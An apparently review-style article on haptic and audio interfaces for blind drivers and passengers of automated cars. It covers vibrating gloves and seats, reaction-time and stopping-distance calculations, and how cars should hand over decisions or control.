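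The car needs a stop signal, a cue reserved for an immediate full stop, which overrides every other cue. A cue based on speed error can be too weak for an emergency, because a car creeping toward a wall at 5 miles per hour is only 5 miles per hour too fast and the driver would get only a mild cue to slow down. SpeedStrip has a threshold for a full stop, separate from its thresholds for speed error. According to Eureka, the vest used in the buggy cued a stop when the car detected a collision it could not avoid. Braking that late can only soften the impact, so a designer should make the signal trigger early enough for the driver to react and brake.

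The signal should also feel different from anything else the driver feels on the road. The wheelchair glove is a good model, because its warning was one long pulse on all nine motors at once, which nobody could mistake for a direction. In a car, the steering cues should probably stop when the warning starts, so that the driver has only one thing to do. But if braking alone will not avoid the obstacle, the driving system should do the steering itself.

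### Steering by other cues

Touch interfaces other than gloves can also guide steering. Sucu (2013), in *Haptic Interface for Non-Visual Steering*, pointed out that most earlier touch interfaces for cars indicated when and which way to turn but not how far, because a sighted driver can judge that by eye. Sucu's interface, intended for drivers dazzled by glare, tracked the car's position to indicate how far to turn as well, and made it possible to steer without sight in small curves. Sucu and Folmer (2014), in *The Blind Driver Challenge*, then used vibrating cues to let blind people steer around a track. They were responding to laws in states such as California and Florida, which required a licensed driver who could take over if a self-driving car malfunctioned, so a blind person who could not steer could not use one alone. That argument is much weaker now that robotaxis carry passengers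 with nobody at the wheel.

The car can also give steering cues by sound, as the buggy's first system did. The computer spoke commands such as "two clicks to the right", and the wheel clicked for every five degrees it turned, so the driver counted two clicks to turn it ten degrees. Inside Science describes this as awkward and notes that it kept blind drivers listening to the computer when they could have been listening to their surroundings. Cues from a glove leave the driver free to listen for a horn or a siren.

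A beep demands less attention than a spoken sentence. In *Blind driving by means of auditory feedback* (2016), researchers at Delft University of Technology tested beeps on people driving a simulator without sight. Drivers were less likely to leave the road when the sound reflected an error predicted for a moment later than when it reflected their current error. They also left the road less often when the sound got louder as the error grew than when the beeps got faster.

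Prediction helps because a car can be in the right place and still be pointing the wrong way. A car in the middle of the lane at 30 miles per hour but 2 degrees off course will be nearly a meter off center two seconds later. A cue based on the car's current position starts too late, and the driver then needs time to react. For a later experiment with 20 people, Bazilinskyy, Bijker and colleagues, in *Blind Driving by Means of the Track Angle Error*, calculated how far off course the car would be pointing two seconds ahead and converted the result into beeps from speakers around the driver.

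The blind racing driver Dan Parker also relied on audio guidance when he set a blindfolded speed record in 2022. Record runs take place on a long, straight course without traffic, so the guidance mainly has to correct drift. The speeds are far higher than on a road with bends, but the guidance doesn't have to direct the driver around them.

Continuous sound seems to help on foot as well. Harvard engineers built Mobilio, a phone app that guides blind walkers with a stream of personalized beeps. In early tests, people using a cane with Mobilio walked faster and hit significantly fewer obstacles than those using a cane with Google Maps, according to Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision* (2026). Walkers can still use the cane to detect some of what the app misses, but drivers have no equivalent tool.

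### How cues fail

Even a well-designed cue is unsteady if the plan behind it keeps changing. The Ford's planner drew a new path every 125 to 500 milliseconds, starting each time from the curve the car was actually following. This suits a self-driving car, which can begin to follow each plan at once, but a human reacts more slowly. Suppose the wheel is straight and a bend requires turning it 40 degrees. The steering angle in the first plan rises from zero to 20 degrees in a quarter of a second, before the driver has reacted. The wheel is still straight when the planner draws the next path, so the angle starts from zero again. The error then swings between 0 and 20 degrees four times a second, and the vibration jumps from finger to finger or disappears before the driver can follow it.

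On a graph, the requested steering angle has a sawtooth shape. D'Angio's software detects the teeth and smooths them before choosing which finger to cue. Smoothing usually delays a signal, so he also measured how far the filtered error lagged behind the raw error. More generally, a planner built for a driverless car needs changes before it will work for a human driver.

Overload was harder to fix, and redesigning the devices for the Ford did not solve it. When D'Angio's drivers used the gloves and the seat together, tracking error (the average gap between the car's instructions and the driver's response) rose by 116% for steering and 90% for speed. A device that works well when tested alone may therefore perform much worse in a car, so designers should test the full set of cues before trusting any of the separate results.

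Drivers also sometimes ignored the speed cues in hard turns, presumably because steering took all their attention. Missing the cues there is risky because a car that takes a bend too fast may run wide or slide. An average over a whole course can hide these lapses, because most of a course is not hard turns.

One remedy is to signal the lower speed well before the bend, so that the driver has finished braking when the steering cues begin. A more drastic remedy is for the driving system to control the speed and leave only the steering to the driver. This takes away part of what the Federation wanted, but it also removes the task that drivers stopped doing under pressure.

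The driver also cannot tell whether still gloves mean that the wheel is at the right angle or that a cable has come loose. Each motor in DriveGrip has a small red light beside it so that a sighted observer can see which finger is vibrating. But the light and motor are wired in parallel, so the light would still come on if the motor had failed. The Ford had software that monitored its components and could pause or stop the car, but this protects better against a crashed program than against a dead motor. Testing the motor on every finger before each drive would help. So would a faint regular pulse to show that the gloves are working, provided it did not make the driver less sensitive to the driving cues.

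A review in the journal *Biomedical Engineering Letters* found that the major commercial visual aids lack hazard warnings that override all other output and do not indicate how reliable each output is, according to the news report *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026). In driving, the stop signal is the equivalent of such a warning.

Reliability cues are harder to transfer to driving. A driver at 30 miles per hour who is told that the gloves' guidance for the next bend may be unreliable cannot check it and has one more signal to interpret. It would be better for the driving system to signal the driver to slow down or stop when its guidance is uncertain.

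### Describing the surroundings

AirPix works somewhat like an air hockey table. The user holds a hand over a panel with 135 holes in an area of 4.9 by 2.8 inches. Valves release compressed air through some of the holes to form shapes, and stronger jets represent obstacles. The team hoped to use AirPix to show lane position and the type and location of obstacles.

The resolution is low for that job. If the holes form a grid of 15 by 9 and the long side covers 150 feet of road, each hole stands for a 10-foot square. A parked car would be about two holes long, and a traffic lane about one hole wide. The user could feel that something was ahead but could hardly judge whether there was room to get past it. Covering less road would show more detail but give the user less warning. People also took seconds to recognize even simple shapes, and the cars around them would have moved by then.

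More recent designs try to inform passengers instead of drivers. *Hey, What's Going On?* (Meinhardt, Rück and colleagues, 2024) began with a workshop that asked four blind and visually impaired people what they would want to know in a self-driving car. They gave the highest ratings to getting their bearings at the destination, the time or distance left, and the reasons for delays and stops, none of which would help a driver steer.

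The researchers then built OnBoard, a panel with raised parts that extend and retract to represent traffic, along with a version that used only sound. Fourteen people tried both in a moving chair that simulated a ride. OnBoard did about as well as the sound-only version on usability, predicting what the car would do and awareness of the situation, but participants rated it slightly more mentally demanding. People with less sight tended to engage more with both interfaces, though individuals varied widely.

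*Light My Way* (Meinhardt, von Abel and colleagues, 2025) presents PathFinder, a system that informs passengers about their surroundings as they get out of the car. It combines a compass needle, five buttons that pop out to mark obstacles near the door, speech, and visual cues. In a preliminary workshop, blind and visually impaired people had wanted touch for an overview and sound for anything critical. In a simulation with a real car door, 16 participants found PathFinder significantly less demanding than sound alone. They felt about equally safe with PathFinder in the city and in the country, but with sound alone they felt less safe in the city. The study measured only perceived safety, so it doesn't show how safe they would have been on a real street.

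Touch raised mental demand slightly in the OnBoard study and lowered it in the PathFinder study, most likely because OnBoard used touch instead of sound, while PathFinder added touch and vision to sound. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a theory by the psychologist Christopher Wickens that tasks compete less for attention when they use different senses. The theory fits the PathFinder result, but drivers of the early Virginia Tech prototypes got steering information through headphones and speed information through a chair, and still had too much to follow, which is a reason not to rely on it. Spreading information over several senses may help people understand one scene without helping them do two things at once.

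The system in *Beyond Vision* (2026) is the closest to the Virginia Tech equipment, since it combines tactile gloves with prompts from the car. The experiment presented blind people with ten common elements of a self-driving trip and measured how accurately and confidently they judged each scene. Using several channels significantly improved their perception of what was happening and made the car's behavior easier to predict.

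All three designs were for passengers, who lose nothing if they take ten seconds to work out why the car has stopped. The results are good evidence for combining touch with sound when a robotaxi explains a delay or a drop-off point. A driver, however, would have to understand the same information and act on it before the car reached the place or object being described.

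## Turning reaction time into speed and distance

A car at 25 miles per hour travels about 11 meters for every second its driver spends working out what a cue means. It also travels before the cue begins, while it senses the road, plans a path and selects a vibration. The driver then has to feel the vibration, decide how to respond and start to move. Response delay includes only the driver's part, from the start of the cue to the first action on the controls.

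### Where the time goes

In the Ford, the machine's delay could be longer than the driver's. Its laser scanners took up to 50 measurements a second, so sensing added very little. But if an obstacle appeared just after the planner had finished a path, the next path might not be ready for half a second. The software then smoothed the steering error, which added another 225 milliseconds by D'Angio's measurement. With a driver who responds in 357 milliseconds, the total can exceed one second, and about two thirds of it passes before the driver feels anything.

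The tolerances can add much more delay. The seat doesn't vibrate until the car's speed differs from the target by 1 meter per second (about 2 miles per hour). In one test, the target speed rose by only 0.3 meters per second each second, so the driver felt nothing for the first 3.3 seconds. They responded 0.7 seconds after the vibration began, which is an ordinary reaction time, but 4 seconds after the target began to change. A sudden change in the target exceeds the tolerance immediately, so it doesn't cause this delay.

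### The measured delays

To turn a delay into a distance, multiply it by the speed:

distance during delay = speed × delay

The last column of the table does this for 25 miles per hour, or 11.2 meters per second.

| Task | Delay | Evidence | Distance at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start turning when the target angle jumps (gloves) | 357 ms | 10 responses for each size of jump and glove setting | 4 m |
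| Start changing speed when the target speed jumps (seat) | 580 ms | 5 responses for each size of jump and seat setting | 6.5 m |
| The same when the target speed rises gradually, counted from the first vibration | 699 ms | 5 responses for each rate and seat setting | 8 m |
| Brake harder at the stop signal | 530 ms | One response | 6 m |
| Understand a simple AirPix display | 2 to 5 s | Early findings with a prototype | 22 to 56 m |

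Like the comparison of glove settings, the glove and seat delays come from a single representative driver. They are a reasonable guide to what a practiced driver can do, but we can't tell from them how much drivers differ. The driver also knew that cues were coming, so someone who has driven for twenty minutes without needing to brake would probably respond more slowly.

The steering delay was about the same for jumps of 30, 60 and 180 degrees, and for two or four active fingers per hand. More possible cues did not add much delay because the driver only has to notice which hand is vibrating to start turning the right way, and can work out how far to turn while the wheel is already moving.

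Drivers took longer to respond to speed cues, which D'Angio attributes to the legs and back being less sensitive than the hands. He had also trained the drivers to give steering priority and to treat ordinary speed corrections as less urgent, so they had little reason to hurry. After the first action, the driver still had to move a foot from the brake to the accelerator, and in the meantime the car moved at only 0.2 meters per second.

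The 530 milliseconds for the stop signal is the least certain figure and the most important for safety. The driver was already braking when the signal came, so the figure leaves out the time to move a foot to the brake. In a separate test with the gloves and seat together, the driver obeyed both stop signals in each of ten runs. Those 20 successes would be compatible with a driver who misses as many as one signal in seven, even if they were independent. They weren't fully independent, because every run used the same recording and the driver could have learned when to expect the signals.

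Two drivers' reactions didn't seem to slow after long sessions. On each of three days, they followed the same steering signal before and after about seven hours of driving with the gloves, and they responded much the same way both times.

### Do blind people react faster?

Laboratory studies suggest that D'Angio's steering figure is close to an ordinary human reaction time. In *A thalamocortical pathway for fast rerouting of tactile information to occipital cortex*, people detected which hand received a small electric pulse, which is nearly the same task as starting to turn toward a vibrating glove. For the left index finger, people blind from birth averaged 288 milliseconds and blindfolded sighted people averaged 323. For the right, the averages were 296 and 315, a difference that was not statistically significant. The blind participants also responded to weaker pulses.

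At 25 miles per hour, the 35-millisecond advantage on the left hand means the car travels about 40 centimeters less before the driver responds. That is less than the difference between an attentive driver and a slightly distracted one, so a designer shouldn't rely on it. The advantage applies to people who were born blind, and many blind adults lost their sight later.

*The Sound of Vision Project* finds no consensus that visually impaired people respond faster to sounds than sighted people. It describes one study in which people who lost their sight later in life were slower than sighted participants, and another in which people blind from birth or early childhood were faster. The age at which participants lost their sight may explain the conflict. A systematic review, *The Cross-Modal Effects of Sensory Deprivation on Spatial and Temporal Processes*, also reports that blind people react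 faster to sounds both in front of them and to the side, but it cites only one study. The review leaves open whether the participants were better at locating the sounds or better at processing their timing.

Replacing sight with touch doesn't seem to slow simple reactions. In *Optimizing electrotactile stimulation intensity for responses under cognitive load*, the median reaction time was 329 milliseconds for an electrical pulse on the skin and 360 for a visual signal. A blind driver waiting for one simple touch cue therefore has no obvious disadvantage compared with a sighted driver waiting for a light to change.

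### Why a quick reaction doesn't mean quick understanding

Sighted drivers do much more than wait for lights to change. Suppose a van has stopped in the lane and a cyclist is pulling out to pass it. The driver has to find both, recognize what they are, judge where the cyclist is heading and decide whether to wait. A driver wearing the gloves can respond in a third of a second because software has already done all this and signals the result as a vibration on one finger. With an informational interface, the driver has to do that work.

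Some driving judgments can't be made instantly, because a single moment doesn't show which way something is moving. *Beat Detection Recruits the Visual Cortex in Early Blind Subjects* gives an idea of how long judgments that depend on a sequence can take, although it didn't study driving. Participants heard or felt a series of pulses and judged whether it had a beat. Average response times for the groups were between about 6 and 8 seconds, with no significant difference between early-blind and sighted people for either hearing or touch. Part of that time must have been spent waiting for the sequence to unfold, but a driver also has to follow a cyclist for a while to tell where they are going.

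Being born blind may save a few hundredths of a second on a simple touch cue, but there is no sign here that it saves whole seconds on a complicated one. The 2 to 5 seconds for AirPix were for simple displays, so a busy intersection would presumably take longer.

### How far it takes to stop

If the right action is to stop, the car also needs room to brake:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

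D'Angio describes a drive in which an obstacle blocked the whole road. On receiving the stop signal, the driver brought the car from 14 miles per hour to a halt in 2.3 seconds. If the car was braking for all of that time, its deceleration averaged 2.7 meters per second squared. An emergency stop on dry pavement can reach about 7 meters per second squared. The table uses both decelerations, with the 530-millisecond delay from the stop-signal test.

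| Speed | Travel during the delay | Total with braking as in the test | Total with hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 4 m | 12 m | 7 m |
| 25 mph | 6 m | 29 m | 15 m |
| 30 mph | 7 m | 40 m | 20 m |
| 65 mph | 15 m | 172 m | 76 m |

Doubling the speed doubles the distance covered during the delay and quadruples the braking distance. For a driver who obeys a stop signal promptly, braking therefore makes up most of the total distance at 25 miles per hour and above. But a driver who needs 5 seconds to understand a display travels 56 meters at 25 miles per hour before touching the brake.

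These totals leave out the time the machine takes to sense and plan. In the worst case for the Ford, that could add another 8 meters at 25 miles per hour.

### Which interface works at which speed

According to Braille Monitor, AirPix was supposed to let drivers make their own decisions about turning, slowing down and stopping. Whether it could do so depends on how far ahead the car can sense the road. The stopping formula, solved for speed, gives the fastest a car can go and still stop within a given distance:

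top speed = √(deceleration² × delay² + 2 × deceleration × distance) − deceleration × delay

Two distances are relevant for the Ford. Its planner searched for a path on a map that reached 30 meters ahead, while its laser scanners could identify objects up to 200 feet away, or 61 meters. With the gentler braking from the test, the top speeds are:

| What the driver does before braking | Time needed | Top speed with 30 m of warning | Top speed with 61 m of warning |
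|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys a stop signal | 0.53 s | 25 mph | 38 mph |
| Understands a simple AirPix display quickly | 2 s | 19 mph | 30 mph |
| Understands a simple AirPix display slowly | 5 s | 11 mph | 20 mph |
| Explores the scene by sound, then chooses | 13.5 s | 5 mph | 10 mph |

The last of these times comes from the blind participants who pointed at roads to hear what was along them before choosing one. All the speeds are upper limits because the calculation leaves out the machine's delay and assumes a stationary obstacle. An oncoming car would shorten the warning time considerably.

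Based on these numbers, a display like AirPix might let a driver decide when to stop in an empty parking lot at about 10 miles per hour. On a city street, it would be too slow for the driver to respond to anything the sensors had just detected. Steering cues and the stop signal suit 25 miles per hour, which was also the highest speed limit on D'Angio's test course. Using them at 65 miles per hour is an extrapolation, and at that speed a driver would travel 10 meters before starting to respond to a glove's signal.

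Informational interfaces work much better when the information comes from a stored map. A driver who takes 14 seconds to choose a highway exit at 65 miles per hour travels about 400 meters in that time, which is not a problem if the car offers the choice 2 kilometers ahead. The same applies to choosing a drop-off point or a detour. A short time budget rules out a decision, and high speed shortens the budget only when the car has to detect something before it can describe it.

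Braking for a sudden hazard allows the least time to react. Suppose a child steps out 10 meters ahead of a car traveling at 25 miles per hour. A driver who brakes hard 0.53 seconds after the stop signal begins hits the child at about 18 miles per hour. If the car applies its own brakes after 0.2 seconds, it hits the child at about 9 miles per hour, with a quarter of the energy it would have had if the driver had braked. This is a strong reason to let the driving system brake at once, even in a car whose driver normally works the pedals.

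### Planning ahead of a known delay

A map shows bends in advance, so the car can send steering cues early to allow for the driver's reaction time. If the delay is known to be 0.7 seconds, the car can send each cue 0.7 seconds early, and the driver's hands will move at about the right time. At 25 miles per hour, this means starting the cue about 8 meters before the point where the wheel should turn.

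D'Angio's team accounted for the driver's delay with the planner's look-ahead setting. To choose its value, D'Angio measured how far drivers fell behind a signal that kept changing, a lag longer than the time they take to start moving. He shifted the record of the driver's steering in time until it best matched the requested steering, and found a lag of about 460 milliseconds. Smoothing added 225 milliseconds, for a total of 685, so the team set the look-ahead to about 700 milliseconds.

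Speed was harder to handle than steering. The same method gave a lag of about 2,000 milliseconds, because the driver has to wait for the error to exceed the tolerance and then for the car to gain or lose speed. Smoothing brought the total to 2,225 milliseconds. The planner shifts the whole plan by one amount, so the look-ahead chosen for steering left about 1.5 seconds of the speed lag uncorrected. To compensate, the software took the target speed from the far end of each plan, usually 2 to 3 seconds ahead.

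This overcorrects by up to 1.5 seconds. Before a bend, that is harmless because the driver just slows down early. But at the end of the bend, the seat could signal the driver to speed up while the car is still turning. A designer could avoid this by using the early target only when it is lower than the current one.

Slowing down also takes distance. On the test course, the driver took about 4 seconds to slow from 25 to 10 miles per hour, which works out to roughly 31 meters. That is slightly more than the planner's 30-meter map, so the speed limits for a sharp bend after a fast straight have to come from a stored route.

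Look-ahead cannot help with a hazard that nobody could have predicted, and it relies on the driver always being equally late. If the driver takes 0.4 seconds longer than expected at 25 miles per hour, the turn begins 4.5 meters too far down the road. If they are quicker than expected, it begins too soon, so a setting that suits one driver may be wrong for another. D'Angio's adaptive program was meant to deal with this by continually updating its model of the driver during the drive. Beginners' delays are longer and more variable, which makes a fixed setting riskier for them.

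### The gate at 15 miles per hour

One part of the test course shows what happens when the driver responds later than the look-ahead allows for. The team lined up barrels, each 4 feet tall and 2.5 feet across, to block at least half of the lane. The only way through was an opening centered 5 feet to the right of the lane's center. D'Angio gives its width as 14 feet in his account of the test but 12 feet in his description of the course. The speed limit was 15 miles per hour, and the blind driver held that speed almost perfectly.

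He was slower to steer. When the planner called for a turn toward the opening, he lagged by about 1,100 milliseconds, and the steering error stayed near 40 degrees the whole time. The car passed the barrels on its left with 3.5 feet to spare. It then kept moving right until it was 7 feet from the middle of the lane and 1 foot from the edge, and then he brought it back to the center.

The look-ahead canceled about 700 of the 1,100 milliseconds. In the remaining 400 milliseconds, a car at 15 miles per hour travels 2.7 meters (about 9 feet), so the whole maneuver took place that much too far down the road. The car came closest to trouble after the gate because the driver was late turning toward the opening and then late turning back. A car that crosses its lane at an angle of 10 degrees moves about a foot and a half sideways in 9 feet.

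He had reacted better slightly earlier on the same lap, also at 15 miles per hour, when a vehicle about 200 feet ahead dropped cardboard boxes into the road and he cleared every one by at least 5 feet. His lag at the gate was therefore probably a lapse. But he was an experienced user of the equipment, chosen from five blind candidates partly for his skill, and a single lapse still used up most of the room he had.

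D'Angio takes the result as evidence that the system is robust to temporary drops in a driver's performance. The system did cope, but the width of the lane helped. Judging by the clearances, the lane was about 22 feet wide at the gate. Most of the course used 18-foot lanes, where the same path would have taken the car's right-hand wheels about a foot over the edge. On a public road, where lanes are commonly 12 feet wide, the car would have been well into the next lane or off the pavement.

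## Handing over a decision or the controls while moving

When a self-driving car comes to a blocked road, it can ask the person inside what they would like to do, and then do it. This is a decision request. In a takeover request, the car asks the person to take the wheel. Almost all the research on handovers in moving cars concerns takeover requests, but a blind user in an ordinary car can act only on decision requests.

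Handing over a decision and handing over the controls are easy to confuse because one person may get both. Herring (2022), in *ERI Publishes Documented Case of a Driver Who is Low Vision*, describes a 53-year-old man with an acuity of 20/182 who drives a Tesla. He mostly supervises the automation, and he checks the road through a small telescope on his glasses before giving the car permission for a maneuver. Giving permission is a decision, but he also has to be ready to steer, so he needs his remaining sight. He had driven more than 10,000 miles with no reported accidents, but this is weak evidence of safety because sighted drivers usually go much farther between crashes.

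Both kinds of request can follow the same steps:

| Step | Decision request | Takeover request |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the limit | The car finds that it cannot continue as planned | The car finds that it will soon be unable to drive |
| Warn | A tone and a pulse in the seat | The same, but more urgent |
| Describe | A voice gives the problem in a few words | The driver looks at the road |
| Offer choices | "Wait, turn left or pull over?" | None, except perhaps a short delay |
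| Confirm | The car repeats the answer | The car checks for hands on the wheel and a deliberate input |
| Act | The car carries out the choice | The driver steers and brakes |
| Fall back | The car follows a safe default | The car stops by itself |

Vibrating gloves would not solve the problem with takeover requests, because if low sun has dazzled the cameras, the driving system has no reliable path to pass on to the driver. Handing over the steering makes sense only while perception and planning still work. If the user wants to drive for a while, for instance, the car can choose a straight, empty stretch of road, announce the change, and take the steering back if the user strays too far from the planned path.

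### How long sighted drivers take

The broadest evidence comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a takeover request or a critical event. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and drivers generally took longer when they had more time. The figures therefore reflect the urgency of the situation as well as how fast drivers could act.

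Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to takeover time. Drivers taking over for the second time were about a second faster than on their first attempt. In the few studies that tested it, drivers whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert ones. We can't infer from this how much time blindness would add, because those drivers could open their eyes.

Averages are also a poor basis for a safety margin. Zhang and colleagues point out that studies excluded people who never responded from their averages, and that nearly all the experiments took place in simulators. Individual times also vary widely, from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in one study of non-urgent takeovers.

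Starting to act is only part of a takeover. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 drivers reacted after 3.12 seconds on average, and how far they could see made no significant difference to their reaction time. An alert can evidently get people to act before they know what is ahead. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) gave drivers eight seconds to avoid a stationary vehicle while traveling at 110 kilometers per hour, with two faster cars approaching in the next lane. The scenario came from an earlier experiment in which 59% of the drivers had a collision.

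Of the abilities Schnebelen and colleagues tested, memory for positions was the most important predictor of success. That makes sense, because one of the faster cars disappeared into the blind spot three seconds after the request. A blind user who listens to a description also has to remember it, so a car should probably offer at most two or three options.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers recommend time budgets of anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds. They propose calculating the budget for each situation:

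time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the studies compared, drivers had 6 seconds to take over and took 2.65 seconds on average, which left most of the time for what came after their first action. If the request comes very early, however, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

### Sound, touch and the content of the warning

Dashboard warning icons, which a blind user cannot see, are also the slowest kind of warning for sighted drivers. When Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same studies, drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster with either sound or vibration than with a visual warning alone, though each comparison drew on five studies or fewer. In their statistical model, which used all 129 studies, sound saved about half a second and adding vibration saved roughly another third of a second.

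A blind user would get sound and vibration together. In *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms*, Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken (2023) describe an experiment with 24 drivers, who reacted faster to this combination than to vibration alone and rated it more useful.

The content of the warning matters as well. In *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026), 40 sighted people took control of a simulated car at 60 miles per hour and steered around roadworks. The warning was an image, a vibration in the seat, or both. It either gave a plain alert, told the driver which way to go, or showed where another car was approaching.

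Drivers were slowest to start steering, at 2.94 seconds, when the seat gave an instruction by vibration alone. They averaged 2.13 seconds across all three kinds of content when they also got an image. They had trained for only ten minutes, and some found the vibrations hard to feel, so the result is weak evidence about practiced users of DriveGrip. But it is a good reason not to use an unfamiliar vibration code in an emergency.

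Plain alerts that combined an image with vibration produced the fastest reactions but also the roughest maneuvers. Peak acceleration averaged 9.1 meters per second squared after a plain alert and 7.6 after a description. The car should therefore use a plain alert when the driver must react immediately, and describe the situation when there are a few seconds to spare.

### Drivers with partial sight

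There seems to be no published takeover experiment with blind participants. The nearest evidence comes from people with partial sight who drove a simulator themselves and reacted to hazards. In *Driving with Central Visual Field Loss II* (Bronstad, Albu and colleagues, 2015), seven people with central vision loss took a median of 2.27 seconds to sound the horn at a pedestrian, compared with 1.17 seconds for seven people with normal sight. Losing half the visual field can be worse, because the driver may not notice the hazard. *The Impact of Visual Field Loss on Driving Skills* cites an experiment in which such drivers missed a median of 60% of the obstacles on their blind side, while sighted drivers missed none.

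Vibration can make up for much of this. Xu, Kölsch and colleagues (2024), in *Directional Vibro-Tactile Hazard Warnings for Drivers with Vision Impairments*, used a seat cushion that vibrated on the side a pedestrian was coming from. It vibrated once the driver, after 1.885 seconds to react, would have to brake harder than 3 meters per second squared to avoid a collision.

| Drivers | Time to brake without warnings | With warnings | Collisions without warnings | With warnings |
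|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central vision loss (11 people) | 2.58 s | 2.04 s | 11% | 0% |
| Half-field loss, hazards on the blind side (12 people) | 2.85 s | 2.28 s | 30% | 1.7% |

People with half-field loss tended to look for the pedestrian before braking, while those with central loss most often braked before finding out what the warning was about. A blind driver could also brake first, and doing so worked here because braking was always the right response. A vibration on one side would not have been enough if the driver had needed to choose between two lanes.

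### Ten seconds at 60 kilometers per hour

Suppose a car traveling at 60 kilometers per hour (37 miles per hour) detects a truck blocking the road 167 meters ahead, a distance it will cover in 10 seconds. There is a side road just before the truck. After a tone and a pulse in the seat, a voice says, "Truck blocking the road. Wait, turn left or pull over?" Those ten words take about 4 seconds at an ordinary speaking rate.

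The other times in the table are assumptions, because nobody seems to have measured them with blind users in a moving car. Allowing one second for noticing is generous if the person is awake, since people respond to an expected touch cue in about a third of a second.

| Step | Time | Total so far | Distance left at a steady speed | Distance left if the car slows from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
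| Notice the alert | 1 s | 1 s | 150 m | 150 m |
| Hear and understand the question | 4 s | 5 s | 83 m | 94 m |
| Choose | 2 s | 7 s | 50 m | 70 m |
| Answer | 1 s | 8 s | 33 m | 60 m |
| Margin | 2 s | 10 s | 0 m | 42 m |

At a steady speed, the user answers 2 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. Takeover studies usually measure the available time this way, but the car needs room to brake, so the last useful moment to answer comes earlier. A gentle stop from this speed, at 2 meters per second squared, takes 69 meters, so the car would have to start braking 5.8 seconds after the alert, while the user is still choosing. It could wait until 8.8 seconds and brake hard, but it might then be hit from behind.

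The car can avoid this by slowing down as soon as it gives the alert. If it brakes evenly to a halt, it takes 20 seconds to cover the 167 meters instead of 10. This requires a deceleration of only 0.83 meters per second squared, roughly what a driver feels after lifting off the accelerator. By the time the user answers, the car has slowed to 36 kilometers per hour with 60 meters left, and it could stop gently in 25 meters. If the user doesn't answer, the car keeps slowing until it stops.

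Warning the user earlier also helps. In *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover*, a request to monitor the road 30 seconds before the takeover cut the time sighted drivers took to look at the road from about 2 seconds to half a second or less in most cases.

The early information doesn't have to interrupt what the user is doing. For *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey (2021) used vibrations to tell people about the traffic while they played a video game in a simulated self-driving car. They answered more questions about the traffic correctly than people without the vibrations, and their game scores seemed no worse. If a blind user already knows about the truck, the voice only has to offer the choices. That might save 2 seconds, so the user would answer with 67 meters left even at a steady speed, almost enough for a gentle stop.

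### When to stop without asking

If the car needs a person to take over driving and its only occupant is blind, no amount of warning time is enough. The car should skip the takeover request and make a safe stop.

A car should ask the user for a decision only if the user can answer in time. If the car has to hold its speed, perhaps because another vehicle is close behind, it should ask only if it could still stop gently after waiting for the answer. For the user in the table, who needs 8 seconds, waiting and then stopping takes 203 meters, or about 12 seconds of warning. Adding Liang and colleagues' average buffer of 6 seconds to the same 8 seconds gives 14 seconds of warning, although their figure comes from drivers who had to steer. Someone who needs 13.5 seconds to explore the scene by sound and choose a road would need 294 meters, or nearly 18 seconds of warning.

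Few sensors can give that much warning of an unexpected obstacle. The 61-meter range of the Ford's laser scanners, for instance, is too short even for a gentle stop at this speed. Most decision requests will therefore have to be based on maps and traffic reports, and the car will have to handle sudden obstacles itself.

After stopping, the car can repeat its prompt with no deadline. But a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, so the fallback should be to continue slowly to a shoulder or parking space whenever the car can still do so safely.

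### When the exchange breaks down

If the user doesn't answer, the car should repeat the request more and more insistently. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* used a simulated car to study people who might have been sleeping. A voice told the driver to take over within 30 seconds, and a tone sounded every 5 seconds, then continuously for the last 5. After that, an alarm sounded and the car came to a standstill. A car with a blind user could escalate in the same way while it slows down. If the user still doesn't answer once the car has stopped, it should call a human operator.

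A quick "yes" can be as uninformative as silence, because the user may have missed half the question or may say yes to everything out of politeness. Signs of this include answering before the voice has finished and asking a surprised question when the car turns. The car can prevent some of these mistakes by asking "wait or turn left?", since "yes" doesn't answer that question. It can then say "turning left" and give the user a moment to cancel before turning.

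The user and the car may also disagree. For example, the user might say "turn left" just as the car detects a cyclist in the side road. If the car waits without explaining, the user may think it didn't hear and repeat the command, or press the stop button. The car should say "waiting for a cyclist" and turn when the road is clear. If it cannot turn at all, it should say so and offer the remaining options. Kronhardt and colleagues argue that users of assistive robots should be able to step in when the robot makes a mistake. In a car, a blind user can step in by requesting a stop.

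Confusion over who is in control is more dangerous, and it can arise even when the driver can see. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied 6,206 takeovers on real roads in cars with Level 2 automation. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation had switched off. They also analysed 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it.

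In some cars with automated driving, pressing a pedal or turning the wheel switches the automation off. This would be a serious flaw with a blind person in the driver's seat, who could grab the wheel in alarm and end up driving. The car should keep control until the user asks for it with a separate, deliberate action, such as holding down a button and confirming aloud.

The user also needs to know who has control at other times. Kronhardt and colleagues report that people who use robot arms have trouble remembering which mode the arm is in. A blind user can't check a symbol on the dashboard, so a voice should say "the car is driving" or "you are steering" at every change and whenever they press a button to ask. A faint pulse in the gloves could also show who has control, if it ran only while the user was steering.

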